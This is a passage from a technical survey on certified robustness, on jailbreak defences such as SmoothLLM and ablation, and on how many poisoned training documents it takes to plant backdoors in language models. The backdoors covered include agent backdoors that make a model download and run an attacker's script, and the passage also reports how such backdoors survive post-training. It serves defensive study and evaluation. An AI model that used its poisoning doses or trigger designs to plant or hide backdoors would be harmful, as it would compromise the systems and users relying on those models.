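*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by a factor of up to 494 on small devices. The method runs the network once, approximates how noise would spread through it, and draws samples from the approximation. The Clopper–Pearson limit covers the randomness of those draws but not any error in the approximation, so an assessor should not rank these certified accuracies alongside the others without a separate bound on that error.

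### What a certified radius leaves out

A radius of 0.5 covers less than it may appear to. In the RobustBench table described earlier, an attacker can change every pixel value by 8/255, or 8 brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this change can have a length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers only 2.3 steps. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers a third of a step. The invisible change that made a model label a panda as a gibbon has a length of about 2.7 at that resolution.

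Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the way researchers present certificates and warn of "security theater". A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, but the label may already be wrong. If an attacker alters a stop sign until the model calls it a speed-limit sign, the procedure may certify "speed limit". The usual guarantee also doesn't cover rotating or shifting a picture, because this changes many pixel values by large amounts. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where to search for a successful attack.

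Their objection matters most in deployment, where nobody knows the true label or whether the input is clean. In an assessment, the test images are clean and their labels are known, so a correct certified prediction rules out every successful attack within the radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the predicted label stays constant if the attacker is limited to changes of that size. Whether real attackers are limited in this way remains an open question, and the certificate provides no evidence about it.

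### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic verification avoids the error rate. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that finding the exact size of the smallest change that alters the prediction is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, so exact methods do not scale to large networks. Practical methods compute a lower bound on that size instead.

One way to guarantee a prediction is to build the network so that its output can change by at most K times the length of any change to the input. If the output has to move by m before the label changes, the certified radius is m/K. Older networks of this kind were small and inaccurate, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion weights. On ImageNet, it certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1.0 and has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, well below the 54.3% that smoothing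 achieves.

The gap is smaller at small radii. On CIFAR-10, their largest model has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. These certificates need only one run of the network, and they hold for the network itself rather than for a vote. But they require a purpose-built network, whereas smoothing works with any network.

### Language models

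Smoothing needs no adaptation when the attacker can change only numbers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to numerical features of network traffic. Robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to their small sample of 200 noisy copies, which could certify a radius of at most 1.83σ at an error probability of 0.001. The attacks may also have been weak, because the researchers designed them against a different model. The two figures also have different denominators, because certified accuracy is measured over all inputs and robustness under attack only over those the model gets right without an attack.

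Guarantees are harder to obtain for ordinary prompts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise cannot be added to discrete text, and that the chat template around a user's message has to stay constant. It proposes a variant of randomised ablation, which hides random parts of the input instead of adding noise.

In the basic form of ablation, each copy of a prompt with n tokens shows the model only k of them. If an attacker replaces r tokens, any copy that hides all r is the same as it was before the attack. The share of votes for an answer can therefore fall by at most

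1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose the model votes on whether a 200-token prompt is harmful, using copies of the prompt that each show only 10 of its tokens. Replacing 5 tokens in the prompt can change up to 22.8% of the votes, so a majority above 72.8% is safe. Replacing 20 tokens can change up to 66%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Showing only 5 tokens per copy reduces that 66% to 41%, but the model must then recognise the harmful request from 5 scattered tokens in more than 91% of the copies.

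SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in N copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. If each copy independently defeats the jailbreak with probability a, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and a = 0.8, the probability of a successful defence is 99.4%. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates a by assuming that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. For GCG and for PAIR, an attack that works through meaning rather than exact characters, success declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. If ε is 30%,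 a falls from 0.8 to 0.56 in the example, and the probability of a successful defence falls to 76%.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the one for images because it depends on how fragile the attack is, which researchers have to measure on known attacks. The guarantee from Gaussian smoothing assumes only a limit on the size of the attacker's change. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for wording that survives random typing errors. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically, and reports that its own version works against adaptive attacks and on closed models. An assessor would still need to establish which changes to a prompt its guarantee covers.

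Real attacks on language models seldom just replace a few tokens. A jailbreak may reword the whole request or wrap it in a long template, and someone who hides instructions in a document can add hundreds of tokens. The ablation bound above does not cover added text, because it compares prompts of equal length. Its certificate also covers only a single yes-or-no judgement about the prompt, not what the model writes if that judgement is wrong.

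## Measuring how much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers use dose-response experiments, like those used to test drugs, to measure how many poisoned examples an attacker must add to the training data to install a backdoor. They train the same kind of model with different poison budgets (the number or share of training examples the attacker controls) and record how the models behave.

### What to measure at each dose

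Each budget, including zero, needs three measurements: how often the planted behaviour appears with the trigger, how often it appears without it, and how well the model performs ordinary tasks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also tested near misses, phrases that resemble the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger, 7% with a near miss and 0% with neither.

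The same model answered 75% of a set of school science questions correctly, down from 95% before fine-tuning. This drop cannot be attributed to the poison, because a model fine-tuned without it scored only 50%. Evaluators should therefore compare a poisoned model's ordinary performance with that of a model trained the same way without the poison.

Researchers also have to repeat the training, because the same poison can work much better with one seed (the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights) than with another. Testing one model on thousands of prompts measures it precisely but gives only one observation of what the poison does. If three training runs out of three produce a backdoor, the exact 95% lower limit on the share of runs that would do so is 0.05^(1/3), or 37%. Raising the limit to 90% takes 29 successes out of 29. Few teams can do that many runs, since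 even a model with 4 billion weights can take days to train on 16 specialised processors.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues ran their largest experiment of this kind as a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training, and they trained three models with different random seeds for each number of documents.

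The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They compared the output for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to Anthropic's summary, perplexity at the end of training had risen by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, it had risen by about 355 to 460 at all four sizes.

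Three runs per combination make 24 models that received 250 documents. If these count as repeats of one experiment, 24 successes put the lower limit on the share of successful runs at 88%. However, the rise in perplexity is not an attack success rate, because an average rise of 240 does not show how many of the 300 prompts produced gibberish.

### Reading a 92.7% success rate

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues studied whether a similar attack could make a model take harmful actions (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour was writing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker.

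They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input, and the other was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. They ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. The table shows the results for the more effective of two poison designs, after all training was complete.

| Model and trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 runs | Success per run | Per-run range over three seeds |
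|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.2–4.0% |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0–1.1% |
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0–0.2% |

The abstract's figure of roughly 92% comes from the first column of results, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its 32 runs succeeds. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, the success rate per run would be about 8%, based on the formula for repeated attempts. The measured rate was 50.9%, so success rates must differ widely between prompts.

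The per-run column is needed to judge a single run, because a 32-run figure of 92.7% is compatible with per-run rates from 2.9%, if each successful prompt succeeded exactly once, to 92.7%, if those prompts succeeded every time. Hu and colleagues chose the 32-run measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That measure is suitable for assessing an attacker who can reach many users. The per-run rate of 50.9% is a better estimate of the risk to one user who triggers the backdoor once.

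The training seeds add more uncertainty than the prompts do. With 995 prompts, each model's success rate is known to within about 3 percentage points. But with only three models, a standard 95% interval for the average success rate over training runs extends from about 20% to 82%.

The control tests support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of runs without a trigger. None of these control prompts contained a path similar to the file-path trigger, so the tests do not establish how closely a path must match it to produce the command. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after the first stage of training and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

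The abstract also reports that success stays above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005%, but this result comes from one training run using the rare string as the trigger, not the file path. In 32 runs per prompt, the model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of all runs. At 0.1% poison, the comparable figure for the same trigger and seed is 20.0% of prompts, not 92.7%.

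### Number or share

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, predicted whether the attack succeeded. Comparing models of different sizes isn't enough to show this, because larger models were trained on more clean data but may also learn faster from each document. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of data are better evidence, because they vary the amount of data while keeping model size fixed.

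Their fine-tuning experiments led to the same conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset. Reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number hardly changes. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

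The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained, including the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. In an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Hu and colleagues had less success with small numbers. They ran these additional tests with the rare string, using one seed each:

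| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
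| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains these results. The three models with 50,000 poisoned documents range from 0.6% to 20.8%, and the one with the highest share had the lowest rate. With one seed per row, chance could account for much of this. The file-path trigger also failed with 250 documents at all three sizes, bringing the failures with that number of documents to five. Even if those five runs counted as repeats of one experiment, the upper limit on the proportion of runs in which 250 documents would work is 45%.

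The two studies also used documents of different lengths. The shares and counts given by Hu and colleagues imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. The 250 documents in the agent study therefore contained about an eighth as many tokens as the dose that produced gibberish. Anthropic notes that attackers could make a poisoned page longer if they were sure it would enter the training data.

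*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of the web pages where an attacker plants text would end up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. An assessor should state whether a reported amount of poisoned data is the amount the attacker publishes or the amount the model trains on.

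Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. The poisoned examples alone had no effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered 72.0% of prompts containing the name in German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all of them were poisoned.

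Their explanation is that when every example contains the name, the data don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task. Clean examples without the name provide that contrast. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect, and Clarke and colleagues found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. An assessor who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when a developer mixes that dataset with other data.

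Damage to ordinary performance does depend on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoning a share ε of the data raises perplexity on clean text by a fraction of about C·εᵃ, where C and a vary with model size and training time. They prove that a would generally be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth, but a was not a whole number in the models they trained. They did not study backdoors. If a fixed number of poisoned documents can install a backdoor, a larger corpus reduces the damage to ordinary performance without removing the backdoor.

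### Survival through clean post-training

Developers usually train a language model first on a large body of text and then on selected examples of good behaviour, a phase called post-training. In the agent study, post-training did not remove the backdoor from the largest model, and the attack succeeded more often afterwards. With the file-path trigger, 30.2% of prompts produced at least one success before post-training. The figure rose to 92.0% after the model learned to imitate example responses, and stayed above 91% through training on human preferences and on command-writing tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial figure to the model's unfamiliarity with the chat format used in the test.

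Souly and colleagues found that post-training could largely remove a backdoor. They trained models that switched to German after a trigger to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced the rate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model to nearly zero. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which may explain why the result differs from that of the agent study. A developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot choose examples to oppose it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents survives realistic post-training.

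An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, supports both possibilities. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of its four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach agents to call a tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The tool gave correct answers, so agents earned rewards for calling it. Unmodified reinforcement learning therefore raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training and between 13% and 30% on others. A test before reinforcement learning would have found almost no successful attacks, so an assessor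 needs to test the final model.

### Larger models and stronger poison

Both main studies suggest that larger models are not safer. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did not weaken the attack, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when trained on the same poisoned corpus. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough for a model trained on 10 trillion, they would make up 0.000004% of its data. But the largest models in the two studies had 13 billion and 4 billion weights, and the largest corpus had 260 billion tokens. Neither group tested more complex behaviour, such as a coding agent inserting a security flaw tailored to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues also left out the intermediate stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now use.

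The measured dose also depends on how well the poison is designed. At 0.1% of the training data, with the same model size and the file-path trigger, one design in the agent study succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the other on 3.2%. Researchers who had tried only the weaker design would have greatly underestimated the risk. Ruling out every possible poison at a given dose requires a proved limit, called a certified poison budget.

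## Guaranteeing a prediction against poisoned training data

A certified poison budget is a number of training examples that an attacker can insert or remove without changing the model's answer to a given input. Researchers can prove that a budget holds if the training method limits how much any one example influences the answer.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such proof for deep networks against arbitrary insertions and removals. Their method has three steps:

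1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Run all k models on the new input and return the class with the most votes.

Inserting or removing an example changes only one part, because the other examples keep their hashes. The models trained on the other parts stay identical and vote as before, so r changes affect at most r votes. At worst, each affected model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer therefore survives

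r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list of classes. If that is the runner-up, the attacker only needs a tie, and the gap in the formula shrinks by one.

Suppose 250 models cast 170 votes for "cat", 50 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. The prediction stays "cat" after any 60 insertions or removals of training images, or any 59 if ties go to "dog". Sixty images are 0.12% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

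Altering an example can count twice, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one. The new version may have a different hash and be assigned to a different part, which changes two models. The same vote therefore certifies the prediction against only 30 altered examples. If the attacker can change only labels and the hash ignores them, each altered example stays in its part and counts once.

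This certificate is deterministic, so it has no error rate, unlike those from randomised smoothing. The proof applies to any two training sets that differ by at most r changes, so an assessor without clean data can train the models on suspect data and count their votes. If the attacker made no more than r changes, the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data. That prediction may still be wrong, and the assessor needs separate evidence about how many examples the attacker could have changed.

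The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only 1/k of the data. An ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, the individual models reach 56% and the vote reaches 70%. With 250 parts, the individual models reach 35% and the vote reaches 56%. Using fewer parts limits the certificate, which cannot exceed k/2.

### Larger certificates from the same data

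The basic proof assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses overlapping training sets to show that the damage is often smaller. The method splits the data into kd parts and trains kd models, each on d of the parts, so each model is still trained on 1/k of the data. A poisoned example now reaches d models, but some of them may already have been voting for another class.

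For example, suppose d is 16, and of the 16 models that use a certain part, 12 vote for the winner, 3 for other classes and 1 for the runner-up. Poisoning that part can narrow the gap by at most 12 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 27 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 had voted for the winner. To certify the prediction against r changes, the assessor calculates this maximum for each part, adds up the r largest, and checks that the total is smaller than the gap.

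*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for other classes. After an ordinary vote, every model chooses whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If 20 of the 30 models that voted for other classes in the earlier example prefer "cat" to "dog", the run-off ends 190 to 60, and reversing it takes more than 65 changes. The attacker could also try to knock "cat" out in the first round or replace "dog" with a stronger opponent, so the certificate is based on whichever of these routes needs the fewest changes.

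The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated size. Both versions of finite aggregation use d = 16.

| Method | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, 50 parts | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Partition voting, 250 parts | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 250 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
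| Finite aggregation with run-off, k = 250 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 20.5% |

The run-off needs no extra training, but finite aggregation multiplies the number of models by d. With k = 250 and d = 16, finite aggregation took 47.3 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours for plain partition voting.

Rezaei and colleagues also report that a version averaging several models per part improves on finite aggregation by up to 27 percentage points. The largest gain comes from CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, where going from 16 to 32 models per part raised the certified share from 27.5% to 47.6% at 20 changes. On a traffic-sign dataset, the same step added less than half a point. An assessor should see the CIFAR-10 result repeated before relying on it.

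Certificates are larger on easier tasks. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, plain voting with 1,200 parts certifies 92.1% of test images against 100 changes and 61.8% against 400.

All these figures assume that the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. A real attacker would have to use one poisoned training set against all the images, so the model's accuracy would be at least the certified share and probably higher. For a budget of one change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues directly calculated a worst possible accuracy of 68.8%, compared with a certified share of 67.9%.

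### The lethal dose conjecture

Better voting rules may not raise certificates much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defence. The conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, then no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. It assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

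If one example in n is poisoned, a sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. The learner then cannot collect enough data for the task without also collecting poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the inputs fall into k clearly separated groups, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to each group. This takes a number of examples proportional to k, and an attacker can defeat any learner by poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/k. They proved the same relationship for a task that requires pure memorisation and for one in which each class follows a normal distribution. The conjecture remains unproven for real images and text.

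If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. Suppose a model needs n examples to be accurate. Splitting N training examples into N/n parts gives each model just enough data, and the winning class leads by a fixed share of the N/n votes. The number of poisoned examples the defence provably tolerates is therefore proportional to N/n, and the remaining way to make large gains is to reduce n. Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). At similar accuracy, the number of poisoned examples tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

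The conjecture also implies that the tolerable number of poisoned examples can grow with the dataset if the task stays equally hard. With ordinary training, this number did not grow in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size.

### Other kinds of certificate

Other methods make different assumptions about the attacker or avoid splitting the data.

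| Method | What the attacker may do | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over labels | Change labels | Deterministic | Linear classifiers only |
| Smoothing over the training set | Make small changes to training images | Holds with a stated probability | Very small certificates |
| Differential privacy | Replace examples | Bounds probabilities over random training runs | Noise reduces accuracy |
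| PECAN | Insert or remove examples and add a trigger to the input | Deterministic | Covers only triggers below a set size |
| Abstract gradient training | Alter, add or remove examples | Deterministic, for one seed and data order | Bounds can be too loose to be useful |
| Exact certification | Alter or replace examples | Exact, for one seed and data order | Very small models |

Levine and Feizi describe two methods that apply randomised smoothing to training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider flipping each training label at random and taking the majority answer of all the models that could result. For linear classifiers, they can calculate this majority without training the models. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies half of the test images against 175 changed labels.

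Weber and colleagues train many models, each on a copy of the dataset with different Gaussian noise added to the images. Their certificate guarantees a prediction if the total change to the training data, measured as a Euclidean length over every pixel of every image, stays within a limit. For a set of 13,007 digit images, the largest limit they reported was 2, equivalent to turning four pixels in the entire set from black to white.

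**Differential privacy.** This is a property of randomised training methods, designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes, a training method M must satisfy

P( M(A) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(B) ∈ S ) + δ.

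A small ε means that no single example has much influence. If δ is zero, replacing r examples can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(rε). Suppose that over the random choices in training, the model answers "cat" with probability p and the runner-up with probability q. "Cat" remains the likelier answer as long as

r < ln(p/q) / (2ε).

With p = 90% and q = 5%, the guarantee holds for up to 14 replacements at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1. An assessor would have to train many models to estimate p and q. The guarantee applies to the average over training runs, so the one model an operator deploys may still give the wrong answer.

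A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input, and researchers disagree about whether partition voting's guarantee covers this. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, say that it does, provided the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, disagree and report breaking partition voting with backdoor attacks. The disagreement is largely about which input is certified. A certificate for a clean photograph of a stop sign does not cover the same photograph with a sticker on it, where the vote may be much closer. If the system counts the votes on the image it receives, the certificate covers that image, including any sticker. But it guarantees only the answer that clean training would have given, and the sticker might fool a cleanly trained model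 too.

PECAN closes this gap by combining partition voting with certificates against changes to the input. For each input, it checks which models provably keep their answer under every trigger up to a given size, and the other models abstain. The certificate assumes that the attacker can turn every abstention into a vote for the runner-up:

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2⌋,

where N₁ and N₂ are the certified votes for the winner and the runner-up, and N₃ is the number of abstentions. As before, the gap shrinks by one if ties favour the runner-up. If 40 of the 170 "cat" models and 10 of the 50 "dog" models abstain, the certificate falls from 60 changes to (130 − 40 − 50)/2 = 20.

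Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a malware dataset. It reduced the average success rate of the BadNets attack from 90.24% to 0.67%, and of an attack on malware detectors from 66.37% to 2.19%. PECAN computes a certificate in seconds, while the best earlier method, which was probabilistic, takes hours. Probabilistic methods typically have to retrain thousands of models for each new input, or divide the permitted error among a fixed number of inputs.

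Certificates that cover only small changes to the input exclude some realistic triggers. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that they do not cover physical objects in a scene or triggers based on meaning.

**Abstract gradient training.** Sosnin and colleagues certify an ordinary training method without modifying it. For each weight, they track a range containing every value the attacker could have caused. At each training step, they calculate the smallest and largest possible gradients under any permitted change to the data, and widen the ranges accordingly. After the last step, the ranges contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all the models within those ranges give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

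These ranges can grow quickly. Suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, one of them poisoned, and each gradient lies between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the poisoned example can shift a weight by up to 0.002 per step, or up to 2 over 1,000 steps. Uncertainty about the weights also makes the gradients of the 99 clean examples uncertain, which widens the ranges further. The guarantee remains valid, but the ranges may be too wide to certify any prediction.

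*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by describing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem. While a solver works on the problem, the best attack found so far gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage, and a mathematical bound gives an upper limit. When the two limits meet, they equal the worst possible damage.

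Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, giving the solver an hour for each problem. On a dataset of 100 examples, it found the exact worst case only for five or fewer changed labels. For more than five, it still produced a valid upper limit on the damage. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Looser methods such as abstract gradient training certified an accuracy of 0% in all these tests, which they attribute to the datasets being smaller than those used in earlier work. Exact certification is therefore most useful for showing how much the faster methods overestimate the damage.

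### Certified budgets and known attacks

On the largest image dataset in these studies, certificates fall far short of known attacks. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They poisoned 32 of them, or 0.0025%, by adding a black square and changing the label. A single model trained on this data assigned 70.3% of test images with the square to the attacker's chosen class.

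Partition voting with 16 parts can certify at most 8 changes, a quarter of the 32 used in the attack. It also reduces accuracy on clean images from 52.5% to 18.3%. Certifying 32 changes would take at least 64 parts, even if all the models agreed. Computing power is less of an obstacle, because Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, although running them took about six times as long as running the single model.

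In practice, voting stopped more attacks than its certificate covers:

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | Attack success, single model | Attack success, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Large square, 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large square, 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Large square, 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Single pixel, 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Single pixel, 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, but these attacks usually need several examples per model. Only the certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, so an assessor should report it separately from the results of attacks that were tried.

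Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their bounds with voting. If each of the 250 models in the earlier example could provably withstand any single poisoned training example, the attacker would need at least two to change each model's vote. The 170-to-50 result would then survive 121 changes instead of 60.

### Language models and fine-tuning

Certifying a language model against 250 inserted documents would require splitting its training data into at least 500 parts if the vote were unanimous, or 1,000 parts if the winning answer led by half the votes. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues into 1,000 parts would leave 260 million tokens in each. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 13 million weights, a thousandth of the original size. Training one such model on each part would take less computing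 power in total than training the original, but none of them would have enough data to learn what the original can do.

Text is also harder to vote on than class labels. The models could choose each token by vote, but the certificate for a whole response would be the smallest certificate among its tokens. Small models often disagree about the next word, so a long response would almost certainly contain a close vote. The proof also requires training that can be repeated exactly, which is difficult when a run is spread over thousands of processors. Methods that bound the weights avoid splitting the data, but they would have to keep their bounds tight through every step of a long training run.

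Fine-tuning is more promising because the models can share what they learned earlier. Levine and Feizi tested this idea on images, against attackers who can change only labels. They trained one network on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained 1,000 small linear classifiers on top of it, each with the labels from one part. The vote was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for plain partition voting with 1,000 parts. For half of the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to stay the same with at least 392 labels changed.

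The same design could protect a classifier built on a language model, such as a filter that decides whether to allow a request. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor needed about 34 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 to succeed 80% of the time. If that dataset were split into 140 parts, each classifier would train on about 700 examples, and inserting any 34 examples could not change the outcome of a 105 to 35 vote. With only 1,000 examples in total, the same vote would require training each classifier on about 7 examples, which is probably too few.

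The certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data. All the classifiers share a pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could change every vote. An assessor who relies on this design needs separate evidence that the pretrained model is clean.

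## Which error rates a backdoor detector can guarantee

Much of the evidence that a pretrained model is clean comes from backdoor detectors. An assessor can bound a detector's false-alarm rate by measuring how it scores a sample of clean models or inputs. Bounding the miss rate requires assumptions about the attacker, because that rate depends on backdoors that the attacker chooses and the assessor has never seen.

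### False alarms and conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that give almost any detection score a known error rate, ranks the suspect's score among the scores of N clean references. If higher scores suggest a backdoor, the p-value is

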